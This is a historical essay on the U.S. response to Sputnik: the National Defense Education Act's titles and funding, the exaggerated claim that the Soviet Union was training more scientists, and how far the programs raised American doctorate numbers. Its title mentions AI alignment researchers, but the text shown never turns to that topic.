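# What Cold War science education programs achieved, and what carries over to training AI alignment researchers

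## What the United States set up, and how its effects can be judged

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next year the United States government sharply raised its spending on training scientists and engineers, whom officials then called scientific manpower. The best-known measure from that year is the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), which President Dwight D. Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958. Its ten parts, or "titles", funded student loans, graduate fellowships, school laboratories, aptitude testing and the study of foreign languages.

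The federal government had been paying for scientific training for more than a decade before Sputnik, though popular histories tend to go straight from the satellite to the National Defense Education Act (NDEA). After 1958, the NDEA was one program among several, and far from the largest source of federal money for science. Its effects are therefore hard to separate from those of everything else going on at the time.

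### What existed before Sputnik

Large-scale federal support for college students began with the Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944, usually called the GI Bill. It paid returning veterans' tuition and living costs for one to four years, depending on how long they had served. Ginzberg, McPherson and Hansen, in *Commissioned Papers*, a set of essays on scientific personnel, report that 7.8 million veterans drew benefits of some kind and that more than 2.2 million of them went to a college or university. Congress meant the law mainly as thanks to veterans, but scientists who supported it also expected it to increase the number of trained people.

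In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run the government's wartime research office, proposed a single agency that would fund basic research and award scholarships and fellowships, with $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth. Congress and President Truman then argued for five years, largely over who should control the agency and whether its money should be spread around the country. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was created in May 1950, and its first real budget, for fiscal 1952 (July 1951 to June 1952), was $3.5 million. By then, according to *The National Science Foundation* by Mazuzan, the NSF's own historian, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institute of Health were already paying for research, and the Commission was supporting fellowships, mostly in physics.

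The NSF started small, in a field that other agencies had largely occupied. It awarded its first graduate fellowships in 1952. Within a few years it was also paying teachers to attend summer institutes, where they spent several weeks learning more of the science or mathematics they taught.

Historians who study the 1950s closely tend to play down 1957 as a turning point. According to *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, Eisenhower's officials were working on the country's need for trained people before Sputnik, when claims about Soviet engineering graduates were already causing alarm. Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, goes further and treats the NDEA as the end of a development that had taken nearly a century. Sputnik changed how much money Congress would approve and how quickly, but the policy had earlier origins.

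### What the Act paid for

Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act*, called the new law "an emergency undertaking to be terminated after four years". He also noted that Congress had left out the limited number of scholarships he wanted. In July, the bill had still included about 23,000 new scholarships a year, averaging $750 each, according to the House Committee on Education and Labor's report, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958). The final version gave undergraduates loans but no scholarships.

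The U.S. Congress declared in the opening section of the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958) that national security required the fullest development of young people's "mental resources and technical skills", and that too few Americans had an education in science, mathematics or modern foreign languages. The next section barred federal officials from any control over what schools and colleges taught, so the government could pay for a school's science equipment but could not tell it which subjects to teach.

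Five titles bear directly on the supply of trained people.

Title II created loan funds at colleges. The federal government put in up to nine dollars for every dollar from the college, and the college chose the borrowers. A student could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. Repayment began a year after the student stopped full-time study and ran for ten years. Interest was 3 percent and did not accrue until repayment began. Borrowers who became full-time teachers in public schools could cancel a tenth of the debt for each year they taught, up to half of it. Colleges had to give "special consideration" to able students who wanted to teach in schools, and to students with strong preparation in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. Students in other fields, such as history, could also borrow if they needed the money and could keep up with the course.

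Under Title III, states received half the cost of laboratory equipment, audiovisual materials and minor remodeling for teaching science, mathematics and modern languages in schools, and had to provide the other half. Congress divided the money by the number of school-age children in each state, giving poorer states more per child. It set aside 12 percent of the equipment money for loans to private nonprofit schools and added $5 million a year for state supervision of the three subjects.

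Title IV paid for graduate fellowships of up to three years. Fellows received $2,000 in the first year, $2,200 in the second and $2,400 in the third, with $400 more for each dependent. The university received up to $2,500 a year per fellow. The fellowships could go only to students in new or expanded graduate programs, Congress wanted those programs spread more widely across the country, and universities had to prefer applicants who were interested in college teaching. None of the conditions concerned the field of study. In the first year, 28 percent of the fellows were in physical science and mathematics and 18 percent in biology, according to the National Science Foundation's *Reappraisal and Reorganization* (1959). More than half were in other fields.

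Title V gave states money to test secondary school students and steer the most able toward college. It separately funded institutes to train school counselors, who received $75 a week while attending. Title VI paid half the cost of university centers for languages that few Americans could study in the United States, along with the history, politics and economics of the regions where people spoke them. It also funded stipends for advanced students who were likely to teach or do other public service, and institutes for language teachers.

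The sums below are the ceilings that Congress wrote into the Act.

| Title | Who received the money | Ceiling, fiscal 1959 | Ceiling, four years to June 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| II: loans | College loan funds | $47.5 million | $295 million |
| III: school equipment and supervision | States; private schools as borrowers | $75 million | $300 million |
| IV: fellowships | Graduate students and their universities | 1,000 fellowships | 5,500 fellowships |
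| V: testing and guidance | States; colleges that trained counselors | $21.25 million | $88 million |
| VI: languages | Universities, advanced students, teachers | $15.25 million | $61 million |

Smaller titles paid for research on using television and film in teaching, for training technicians, and for a science information service inside the NSF.

An authorization of this kind permits spending, but the money comes through a separate appropriation, and in 1958 Congress appropriated far less than it had authorized. *A Report from Washington*, which Krettek wrote that September for the country's college librarians, gave the estimated cost of the four-year program as $887 million and the sum Congress had voted to start it as $40 million. The first-year ceilings in the Act add up to about $177 million, excluding parts such as the fellowships that had no dollar limit. Loans at first got $6 million,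 enough for perhaps eleven thousand students, out of a possible $47.5 million. Counselor institutes got $2 million of a possible $6.25 million.

Congress evidently added to this during the year, since the NSF's review of 1958–59 records $30.5 million in loan funds shared among 1,201 institutions, still only about two-thirds of the ceiling. The billion-dollar figure quoted for the NDEA is usually what Congress authorized, and funding on that scale did not reach students in the first year.

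The Act also continued past its scheduled end. In 1964 Congress amended a loan clause that already allowed $135 million for fiscal 1965, nearly three times the first-year ceiling.

### The programs alongside it

The National Science Foundation (NSF) grew faster than had been expected a few years earlier. Congress more than doubled its appropriation for fiscal 1959, to $134 million, according to the *NSF History Wall mural*. The NSF's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1963* (1963) shows $322.5 million, and the agency says its budget was nearly $500 million by 1968.

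Much of the early growth went to education. The National Science Foundation's education funding rose from $20.5 million in fiscal 1958 to $62.5 million in fiscal 1959 (National Science Foundation, 1959), more than Congress first provided for the entire NDEA. The agency used the money to expand the teacher institutes and pay a committee of scientists to write a new high school physics course. About 6,000 high school students spent part of their summer on campuses and at research sites, and some 2,200 undergraduates worked on research projects. The agency also awarded 1,100 of its standard graduate fellowships, slightly more than the NDEA's 1,000, and only to people in science, mathematics and engineering.

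Congress also created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in July 1958, five weeks before the NDEA, and from 1962 NASA paid for traineeships for doctoral students in fields related to its work. For the student, a traineeship is much like a fellowship. But the National Science Foundation (1971) explained that, for its own awards, universities picked the trainees, while the agency picked fellows in national competitions.

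The biggest stream of money was labeled as research rather than education. Federal funds for research at universities rose from $0.6 billion in fiscal 1959 to an estimated $1.8 billion in 1965, according to NSF figures reported by the Tax Foundation, a public finance research group. Total federal spending on research and development, most of it outside universities, rose from about $3 billion in 1956 to $15 billion in 1965. Professors used part of their grants to hire graduate students as research assistants, so this money also paid for training, although nobody had to count it that way. The NSF estimated that about 2,000 research assistants and associates were training on its research grants in 1959.

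The NDEA looks modest beside those figures. Its four-year cost, as Krettek reported it, equals about half of what universities received for research in 1965 alone. The Act was also only part of federal spending on education, which the Tax Foundation puts at $343 million in 1956 and $886 million in 1960, before the larger programs of the mid-1960s.

### Four questions to ask of any training program

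Because the United States ran so many programs at once, it is more useful to judge each mechanism separately than to ask whether the response to Sputnik worked. Four questions cover most of what that requires.

The most important question is whether the people were additional, meaning that they would not have trained without the program. A loan to someone who was going to study chemistry anyway may be kind, and may be good policy, but it does not increase the number of chemists.

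A separate question is whether a program was directed, meaning that its trainees went into the fields it was meant to fill. This is harder to judge for the NDEA because its parts had different targets. Title IV, for example, favored future college teachers, so a fellowship that produced an English professor met the program's conditions without adding to the supply of physicists. Judging whether a program was directed therefore requires first identifying its target.

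An effect is durable if it lasts after the money or the alarm has faded. Less than two years after Sputnik's launch, the NSF was already complaining in its review of 1958–59 that the "feeling of crisis waned" and that too many Americans were slipping back into complacency. At that point, a student whom Sputnik had drawn into physics in 1958 still had most of their training ahead.

That leaves the training lag, the time between a decision to fund training and the point when the trainee can do research unaided. The dates in the Act allow a rough estimate. A fellow who started in the autumn of 1959 and used all three years would have finished in 1962, just as the original four-year program was due to expire. The lag was much longer for schools. A sixteen-year-old who sat a Title V aptitude test in 1959 would have left high school around 1961, finished college around 1965, and completed a doctorate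 around 1970. Congress passed the law as an emergency measure, but some of the people it was meant to produce would not have finished training until about twelve years later.

### Why a rise after 1958 proves little

American universities produced many more scientists in the 1960s than in the 1950s, but that increase alone does not show that the laws passed in between caused it. An invented example shows why.

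Suppose a country awards 1,000 science doctorates in 1954, and the number rises by 50 each year because more young people are going to college and industry is hiring. In 1958, when the country awards 1,200, the government begins to award 200 fellowships a year, and each fellow takes five years to finish. In 1963 the first 200 fellows graduate and the country awards 1,450 doctorates. A minister can truthfully say that annual doctorates have risen by 250 since the program began and that 200 of the new doctors held its fellowships.

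But the old growth of 50 a year would also have reached 1,450. In this country the fellows would have trained anyway, on a professor's grant or a spouse's salary, so the program changed only who paid. It had even less to do with the growth between 1958 and 1962, because no fellow had finished by then.

The minister needs to know how many doctorates the same country would have produced in the same years without the program. Nobody can observe that number, so researchers have to estimate it from the earlier trend, from another country or from similar people whom the program passed over, and each method can go wrong. Perhaps growth would have stalled in 1960 without the fellowships, in which case the minister would have a point. The starting year also matters a lot. According to Ginzberg and colleagues, American engineering schools graduated 52,000 people in 1950 and 30,000 in 1952, so later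 growth looks impressive when measured from 1952 but may nearly disappear when measured from 1950.

Fellowships are also hard to judge because of the selection effect, the error of crediting a program with success that its chosen participants would have had anyway. Suppose 1,000 students apply for 200 fellowships, and 80 percent of the winners finish a doctorate, against 50 percent of those who lost. The judges were trying to pick the strongest applicants, so if they had any skill at this, the winners were already more likely to finish. If 75 percent of the winners would have finished without the money, the fellowships added 10 doctorates, rather than the 60 calculated from the gap of 30 percentage points.

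One could make the same mistake in judging the real competitions. In 1959 the NSF chose 1,100 graduate fellows from 4,506 applicants "solely on the basis of ability", so they might have done well without the fellowship. A list of fellows who later became distinguished is therefore weak evidence that the fellowship helped. A fairer test would compare the fellows who only just won with the applicants who only just missed. The NSF gave honorable mention to 1,979 people that year, who might have served as the comparison group.

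### The 2005 study for the White House

In 2005 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy commissioned a study of what the NDEA had achieved from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that works for federal agencies. The White House had asked about the country's scientific and technical capabilities, particularly the teaching workforce. The resulting report, *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), used the available data and historical texts to examine four of the act's ten titles: loans, school equipment, fellowships, and testing and guidance.

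They concluded that the four titles "contributed to general upward trends" during the years when they were in force. The wording is careful and weaker than it may sound. The trends were upward, and the Act put money behind them. The minister's fellows in the invented country contributed to the rise in doctorates in the same sense. But we can't tell from a contribution of unknown size how much lower the numbers would have been without the Act, which is the question of additionality.

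Flattau and colleagues also credited the Act with broader social change, because it enabled students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college. The Act could have widened access to college in this way even if it added very few scientists.

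## The claim that the Soviet Union was training more scientists

In 1958, people who wanted Congress to pay for education said that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. The figure came from careful scholarship, but most people who repeated it left out what the scholars had counted.

### What DeWitt and Korol counted

Two Russian émigrés in Cambridge, Massachusetts, compiled the figures behind this claim. Nicholas DeWitt, at Harvard's Russian Research Center, published *Soviet Professional Manpower* in 1955 and a longer successor, *Education and Professional Employment in the USSR*, in 1961. Alexander Korol, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Soviet Education for Science and Technology* in 1957. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) traces what became of their figures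 and notes that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was secretly funding the research centers where both men worked.

DeWitt and Korol both warned that readers could easily misread the totals, and Kaiser (2020) went through their reasons in a lecture. Soviet degrees were extremely narrow. A student might specialize in one of eleven branches of non-ferrous metallurgy, where an American would have studied metallurgy. Many Soviet engineers went into administration and never did technical work. Standards were uneven, and DeWitt and Korol suspected that colleges passed weak students when falling behind the quotas in a five-year plan. Part-time students, who held full-time jobs and took their degrees largely by correspondence, made up about a third of enrollment in the early years and more than half by 1960. Some of them had one instructor for every eighty students and never saw a laboratory,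 even in organic chemistry.

Korol thought the problem was so serious that he refused to print Soviet and American enrollments side by side. DeWitt printed them after long warnings and included an appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of Soviet statistics.

DeWitt was less cautious in public. Four weeks after Sputnik, he told a conference that the satellite had shown the superiority of Soviet scientific training, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Sputnik Called Proof Of Russian Advances* (1957). The Harvard Crimson's *Research Associate Makes Report on Soviet* (1960) reports that, while previewing his second book, he put the Soviet Union "way above" the United States in training engineers. So Kaiser is right about the books, but DeWitt simplified them too, as journalists did.

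### From engineers to scientists

The alarm began well before Sputnik. In November 1954, after DeWitt previewed his findings in the journal *Science*, the *New York Times* announced in a headline that Russia was overtaking the United States in training "technicians".

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Engineering and Scientific Manpower in the United States* (1956) shows how the claim then grew. Harris Collingwood of the Library of Congress compiled the study for Congress, relying heavily on DeWitt. He began by reporting that the Soviet Union was graduating about two and a half times as many *engineers* as the United States. Later he cited the president of the American Chemical Society, who believed it was graduating nearly three times as many *engineers and scientists*. In the preface, Melvin Price, the Illinois congressman who had requested the study, made a similar claim about graduates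 in "engineering and science" and called for a federal "crash program".

Collingwood also printed the figures that a reader would have needed to check this. The Soviet numbers are DeWitt's, for 1954.

| Field | Soviet graduates, 1954 | American first degrees, 1954 | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 53,000 | 22,329 | Soviet Union, 2.4 to 1 |
| Agriculture | 18,000 | 7,832 | Soviet Union, 2.3 to 1 |
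| Health and medicine | 24,000 | 23,616 | About equal |
| Everything else, including science, mathematics and teaching | 78,000 | 304,922 | United States, 3.9 to 1 |
| Total | 173,000 | 358,699 | United States, 2.1 to 1 |

The Soviet Union did lead in training engineers, at least on paper. Part-time students don't explain the lead, because Collingwood listed 57,000 graduates of extension courses separately and most of them were in other fields.

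The comparison becomes less reliable when it includes scientists as well as engineers. Collingwood counted 31,178 American first degrees in science that year. Adding the 22,329 engineers gives 53,507, almost exactly the number of Soviet engineers alone. The Soviet lead in the two fields combined was therefore about as large as the number of Soviet science graduates, and Collingwood had no separate figure for them. They were somewhere among the 78,000 graduates in "everything else", of whom 70,000 had taken degrees that the Soviet authorities classed as education.

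Collingwood's summary made the comparison worse. He added agricultural, health and "socioeconomic" graduates to the engineers to get 104,000 new Soviet "engineers and scientists", and compared this with 96,764 in the United States and Western Europe combined. He admitted that several thousand of the Soviet graduates were social scientists, whom the American statistics left out. But the 104,000 also included 24,000 graduates in health and medicine, without whom the Soviet total would have been about 80,000, well below the Western figure.

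Kaiser found the same problem in DeWitt's tables. People had reached "two to three times" by combining the columns for engineering, agriculture and health, leaving out the natural sciences and mathematics. When he dropped agriculture and health and added science and mathematics, the Soviet advantage shrank by a factor of ten. In his lecture he called the result "basically a tie". If the factor of ten applies to the margin, a lead of 100 to 200 percent became one of 10 to 20 percent, even with correspondence students still counted. In physics, the field that people worried about most, DeWitt's tables showed the United States ahead by two to one, and later assessments confirmed this.

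Kaiser slightly overstates the case when he writes that the data supported the famous ratio only if one lumped the three fields together. Engineering alone passed two to one in 1954, though the data did not similarly support the claim about scientists.

Even a correct count of graduates would not have shown that the United States had too few. The CIA's *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR* put the scientific and technical workforce of each country at about 1.2 million, and estimated that the Soviet Union had roughly 120,000 people in research against 210,000 in the United States. A former Air Force personnel planner wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) that "no one really knows" how many scientists American employers needed. Engineers had been losing their jobs in that year's recession, and some companies hired more engineers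 than they could use so they would look qualified for government contracts. He still thought demand probably exceeded supply, but he pointed out that a student who started college in 1958 would be no help until 1962.

Qualifications like these rarely reached the public. Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission cited the ratio without them in speeches and in testimony to Congress, and newspapers reported their remarks. By November 1956, *Parents' Magazine* was warning readers in an article titled "The Coming International Brains Race", which Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* includes among its examples.

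### The physicists and the satellite

Sputnik gave the ratio a much larger audience, and some prominent physicists saw at once that they could use it.

I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate, chaired the government's Science Advisory Committee and knew President Eisenhower from Columbia University, where Eisenhower had been president. At a meeting on 15 October 1957, eleven days after the launch, Rabi urged Eisenhower to use the satellite as a pretext for training more American scientists. According to Kaiser, the notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi, or at least some of his colleagues, did not believe there was a gap in numbers to worry about.

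Elmer Hutchisson, who directed the American Institute of Physics, wrote to his education committee in December that Sputnik offered an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, repeated the "two to three times" ratio to journalists and in radio talks. Kaiser found the typescripts in Bethe's papers. Bethe read the ratio on air even though he had written questions to himself in the margins, asking where it came from and how anyone had calculated it.

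If the notes are accurate, Rabi looks worst of the three, because he recommended an argument he may not have believed. Bethe only failed to check something. Hutchisson was doing what the head of a professional society is paid to do, and Kaiser is fairly forgiving of all three on those grounds.

Kaiser compares the episode to a speculative bubble, borrowing from the economist Robert Shiller. In Shiller's account, hype about an asset attracts attention, commentators amplify it, and rising prices seem to prove it right, which draws in more buyers. In Kaiser's comparison, the bare ratio was the hype, physicists and journalists amplified it after Sputnik, and the NDEA provided the feedback by funding training, which increased the number of students.

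The first two steps fit the evidence well, but Kaiser overstates the third. He counts 7,000 NDEA graduate fellowships in the first four years, or 1,750 a year, and compares them with the 2,500 doctorates a year that American universities had been awarding in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. He concludes that the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences rose by 70 percent overnight. That would be true only if every fellow had been in those fields. Kaiser describes the Act's money as restricted to defense subjects, but the fellowships had no such restriction, so the real increase in those fields was smaller. The Act can therefore account for only part of any bubble in physics.

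### Getting a bill past the House

The ratio mattered in Congress because supporters of federal aid to education had been losing there for years. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled in an oral history interview in the early 1980s that the Senate had passed one aid bill after another, mostly to build schools and raise teachers' pay, and that every one had failed in the House.

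McClure blamed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose own three Rs, he said, were "Reds, race, and religion". Opponents called federal aid socialism. Catholics wanted a share for their schools, and many Protestants objected. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, would propose an amendment against racial discrimination, and Southern members who might have backed the bill then voted against it. According to McClure, some opponents of aid encouraged Powell to propose the amendment so that Southern members would vote against the bill.

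After Sputnik, McClure wrote a memo urging his chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, to present education as a matter of defense, and had a friend in Hill's office put it on top of the pile. In the House, another Alabama Democrat, Carl Elliott, had the same idea. He had entered Congress after the 1948 election hoping to create college scholarships, and he was away holding hearings on education when he heard about Sputnik. His aide Mary Jolley recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that he told his staff, "This is our chance to do something."

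The committee staffs spent the next two months asking scientific societies, language teachers and education lobbyists what they wanted, and put many of their requests into one bill. They called eminent scientists as witnesses. McClure recalled that if anyone brought up socialism, they could point to Edward Teller, the physicist best known for the hydrogen bomb.

McClure also claimed credit for the name of the Act. He thought it a "God-awful title", because he believed education exists to develop the mind, but he could not see how anyone would attack it. According to *The NDEA and American Education* (Davis, 2011), Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas later claimed to have suggested the same words for the same reason. Both men were recalling a success many years later, so neither claim is very secure.

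Elliott then let the House remove the bill's scholarships, which were the main target of members who disliked federal spending on education. The rest passed easily, and McClure doubted that anyone had read the other titles. The defense label also led to a loyalty oath. Late in the Senate committee's work, a Republican senator proposed requiring one from people who received money under the Act. Hill accepted it, expecting to remove it later, but could not. Universities protested the oath for years.

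Kaiser draws on the historian Barbara Barksdale Clowse's 1981 book about the passage of the Act. Clowse called the Sputnik scare a "Trojan horse" and concluded that the bill's supporters were "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy". McClure's memories support her account, and he was proud of what he had done.

### Whether the Act needed Sputnik

Other historians disagree with Clowse's reading, which can make the policy look improvised. In *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, Erwin Johanningmeier describes committees that had been working on the supply of scientists since 1953. Their case depended on American population and enrollment trends rather than Soviet degree counts. Because Americans had few children in the 1930s, the number of working men aged 25 to 34 was set to fall by about 750,000 over the decade ahead. Meanwhile, officials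 expected the number of college students to grow by half between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s. The committees proposed bringing in more women and removing the barriers that kept Black Americans out of science and engineering. Their argument was harder to publicize than the "two to three times" claim, but it was a better one for training more people.

In *More Than Science and Sputnik*, Urban (2010) also treats the Act as part of a longer fight over federal aid and credits it with breaking a "logjam" of opposition. Davis, who worked in Washington for an association of educators in the summer of 1958, reviewed the book and agreed that the Act did not focus on science and affected colleges much more than schools. But he insisted that the public reaction to Sputnik "absolutely energized" support for the Act.

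Davis also recalls that Congress had a second education bill before it that year, the Murray–Metcalf bill, which would have paid for teachers' salaries and new school buildings. The leaders of the National Education Association, the main teachers' organization, preferred it. Both bills had the alarm over Sputnik in their favor, but Murray–Metcalf never reached the floor of either chamber. Alarm about the Soviet Union was evidently not enough to pass general aid to schools, though it was enough to pass a collection of narrower programs with a defense label, most of which resembled things the government already did.

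It is harder to say whether those programs could have passed without Sputnik. The earlier bills that died in the House were also mostly general aid, so nobody had tried the narrower kind in calmer times. Davis remembers that even the NDEA was making little progress in late June 1958, nearly nine months after the launch. Still, after a decade of failure, Eisenhower signed the act less than a year after Sputnik, and it is difficult to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

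### Good policy from a bad number

One could accept all of Kaiser's corrections and still think the lobbyists did the right thing. Kaiser himself writes that more money for higher education is "hardly an evil thing". Able students were missing college because they couldn't afford it, however many engineers the Soviet Union had, and the Act's loans could help them. The ratio helped win votes for the Act, but correcting it would have required changes to hardly any of the Act's clauses.

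The argument is weaker for the parts of the response that were meant to close the supposed gap. A government that decides how many physicists to train by comparing itself with a rival can train the wrong number if the count is wrong. Support that rests on fear may also disappear when the fear does, which became important for young physicists when their job market collapsed after 1968. A false claim also reduces trust, though nobody seems to have suffered much for this one at the time.

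Federal aid to education outlasted the alarm that helped bring it about. James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser after Sputnik, later described how "forward-looking" officials and educators had used the public reaction to get past the old barrier to federal aid. State and local school officials gained access to federal money in 1958 and never lost it. The NDEA also provided a model for the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, a much larger program of aid to schools that Congress passed in 1965.

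## Did the number of scientists rise because of the programs?

The alarm over Soviet graduates came just before a large expansion in American research training. American universities awarded 8,773 research doctorates in 1958 and 33,755 in 1973, according to *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*, the official count by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF's statistical office. The number then stayed between about 31,000 and 33,000 a year until the late 1980s. These totals cover every subject, from physics to history.

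The number of doctorates nearly quadrupled in fifteen years. The programs that began or grew after Sputnik may have contributed, but several other factors were also pushing the number up, and some of them had started much earlier.

### How fast doctorates grew

*U.S. Doctorates in the 20th Century* (Thurgood, Golladay and Hill, 2006) extends the series back to 1900. Combining its figures with the official count gives these growth rates.

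| Period | Doctorates at the start | Doctorates at the end | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1940 | 562 | 3,277 | 9.2% |
| 1946–1950 | 1,990 | 6,535 | 35% |
| 1950–1954 | 6,535 | 8,708 | 7.4% |
| 1954–1958 | 8,708 | 8,773 | 0.2% |
| 1958–1961 | 8,773 | 10,413 | 5.9% |
| 1961–1970 | 10,413 | 29,498 | 12.3% |
| 1970–1973 | 29,498 | 33,755 | 4.6% |
| 1973–1985 | 33,755 | 31,295 | −0.6% |

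Growth of 12 percent a year for nine years is unusual, but starting from 1958 makes the growth look faster, because universities had awarded almost as many doctorates in 1954 as in 1958. The number rose by 10.6 percent a year from 1958 to 1970, but by only 7.9 percent a year from 1954 to 1970. The National Science Foundation's *Historical Background*, a chapter of the same report, gives an average of almost 7 percent a year from the start of the century to the early 1970s.

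The year-by-year figures give more support to the idea that the programs had an effect. Growth rose from 7.0 percent in 1961 to 10.4 percent in 1962 and stayed at about 10 percent or more every year until 1970. The first NDEA fellows could have finished in 1962, the year growth picked up.

But few students were that quick. *The Changing Composition of American-Citizen PhDs* (Groen and Rizzo, 2004) reports that the median person who earned a doctorate in 1966 had finished college eight years earlier. Most people who earned doctorates in 1962 must therefore have graduated from college before Sputnik. The new funding could have helped them finish or drawn them back from a job, but it could not have led them to study science as undergraduates.

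### Which fields grew

Science grew no faster than other subjects in the decade after Sputnik. It should have grown faster if programs meant for science had caused the increase. The table compares the five years around the launch with the five years a decade later, using figures from Thurgood and colleagues.

| Field | Doctorates, 1955–59 | Doctorates, 1965–69 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 3,145 | 13,122 | 4.2 times |
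| Mathematics | 1,254 | 4,325 | 3.4 times |
| Biological sciences | 5,764 | 12,377 | 2.1 times |
| Physical sciences | 7,527 | 14,897 | 2.0 times |
| All science and engineering | 28,308 | 66,183 | 2.3 times |
| Education | 7,639 | 17,945 | 2.3 times |
| Humanities | 6,597 | 15,029 | 2.3 times |
| All other fields | 15,711 | 37,189 | 2.4 times |

The NSF counts psychology and the social sciences as science, so "all science and engineering" includes them. "All other fields" includes education and the humanities.

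Over a longer period, doctorates in science and engineering grew more slowly than those in other fields. Their annual number rose from about 6,000 in 1958 to 18,000 in 1974, or roughly 7 percent a year, according to the National Academies' *Total Ph.D. Degrees*, but their share of all doctorates fell from 65 percent in 1958 to nearly 50 percent in 1978. The physical sciences had been the largest field since 1920, but education overtook them in 1962 and stayed ahead for the rest of the century, according to the National Science Foundation chapter *Field Choices and Demographic Characteristics of Doctorate Recipients*.

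So the response to Sputnik as a whole was only weakly directed toward particular fields. This was consistent with the design of the NDEA, whose fellowships were open to every field and favored future college teachers. The exceptions were engineering and mathematics, which officials worried about and which grew much faster than the rest. But even in engineering, the Act may not explain all of the growth. Universities awarded 5,971 engineering doctorates in 1960–64, nearly twice as many as in the previous five years, and many of those engineers must have started graduate school before the Act could help them.

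### Whether science enrollment was flat

Some writers deny that there was a boom. In a New York Academy of Sciences article, *A Case for American STEM Education*, Dove (2010) calls the story of students rushing into science after Sputnik "mostly fiction" and writes, without giving figures, that college enrollments in science and engineering "remained virtually flat throughout the 1960s".

He is wrong about graduate students. The number studying for advanced degrees in science and engineering rose from about 121,000 in 1960 to 252,000 in 1970, and the number of doctorates in those fields rose too.

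He is also wrong about the number of undergraduates, though right about their share. Colleges awarded about 121,000 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 1960 and 264,000 in 1970, mostly because many more students earned degrees. Science and engineering made up 31 percent of all bachelor's degrees in 1960 and 32 percent in 1970. The National Academies' *Total Bachelors Degrees*, which also counts health sciences, lists 120,000 science and engineering degrees in 1958 and 340,000 in 1974, with a similarly steady share of a little over a third.

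Dove's claim is closest to true for the subjects people usually associate with the space race. Colleges awarded 53,865 bachelor's degrees in engineering and the physical sciences in 1960 and 53,982 in 1967, while the number of first degrees in all subjects, including law and medicine, rose by half. Most of the increase in degrees counted as science came from the social sciences, where annual degrees rose from about 31,000 to 117,000 over the decade, and from the life sciences, where they roughly doubled.

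The number of engineering degrees even fell for a while. Students who entered college in the autumn of 1958, the first to do so after Sputnik, mostly graduated in 1962. Colleges awarded 34,735 engineering degrees that year, down from 37,808 in 1960, and fewer still in 1963. The number did not pass its 1960 level until 1969. The recession of 1958, when engineers were losing their jobs, may have deterred more students than Sputnik attracted. Mathematics degrees, however, rose from about 11,000 in 1960 to 29,000 in 1970, which is the best sign in the undergraduate figures that some students did respond.

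### Veterans and the baby boom

Returning soldiers were the main cause of the growth before 1955. The National Science Foundation, in its chapter on field choices, attributes the surge in men's doctorates in the 1950s largely to the GI Bill. Pent-up demand from the war was exhausted by the mid-1950s, according to its historical chapter, so Second World War veterans cannot explain much of the growth in the 1960s.

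The years just before Sputnik are hard to interpret because veterans were finishing their doctorates and leaving while younger students replaced them. The flat total between 1954 and 1958 could therefore hide a rise in the number of non-veteran students, which would have shown up in the total in the 1960s even if Congress had done nothing. Treating those four years as the normal trend would then give the programs too much credit.

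The baby boom came too late to explain the rise in the number of scientists, though it is a popular explanation. The first baby boomers reached college in 1964, when, as Kaiser reports, first-year enrollments rose 37 percent in a single year. But the median age of people earning doctorates in the early 1960s was about 32. At that age, someone who finished in 1970 was born around 1938, and the first baby boomers would have finished in about 1978, when the number of doctorates was falling.

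The generation born in the 1930s was small, which worried Eisenhower's officials and should have held down the number of doctorates. The baby boom could still have raised the number indirectly, because colleges expecting many more undergraduates needed more professors, and good academic jobs make graduate school more attractive. Kaiser gives the baby boom "a supporting role" at best, which seems right.

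Groen and Rizzo offer a more useful way to separate population from everything else. For Americans, they write the number of doctorates in a year as

doctorates = bachelor's degrees nine years earlier × propensity

where propensity is the proportion of a college class that goes on to earn a doctorate. The nine years stand for the typical gap between the two degrees. Propensity was 4.2 percent for the doctorates of 1963 and 7 percent for those of 1971, and it then fell to 2.6 percent by 1982.

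Americans earned roughly 2.4 times as many doctorates in 1971 as in 1963. The rise in propensity accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (7 divided by 4.2), and larger college classes account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

The NDEA did little to enlarge the class behind the 1971 doctorates, which entered college around 1958, before the Act lent anyone money, and graduated around 1962. The Act may have kept a few of those students from dropping out, but any effect it had on doctorates by 1971 would have had to come mostly through propensity, the share of graduates who went on to earn doctorates. If propensity had stayed at 4.2 percent, Americans would have earned about 16,000 doctorates in 1971 instead of about 27,000.

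This puts a rough ceiling of 11,000 on the effect of everything that made graduate school more attractive between 1963 and 1971, including the draft, research jobs and the market for professors as well as fellowships. It excludes any effect already present in 1963.

### The draft

For about twenty years after the late 1940s, male science students could defer military service while they studied. The government ended these deferments for most graduate students in 1968, with exceptions mainly for medicine and related fields. Until then, staying in graduate school was a way to avoid Vietnam, which may explain some of the rise in doctorates.

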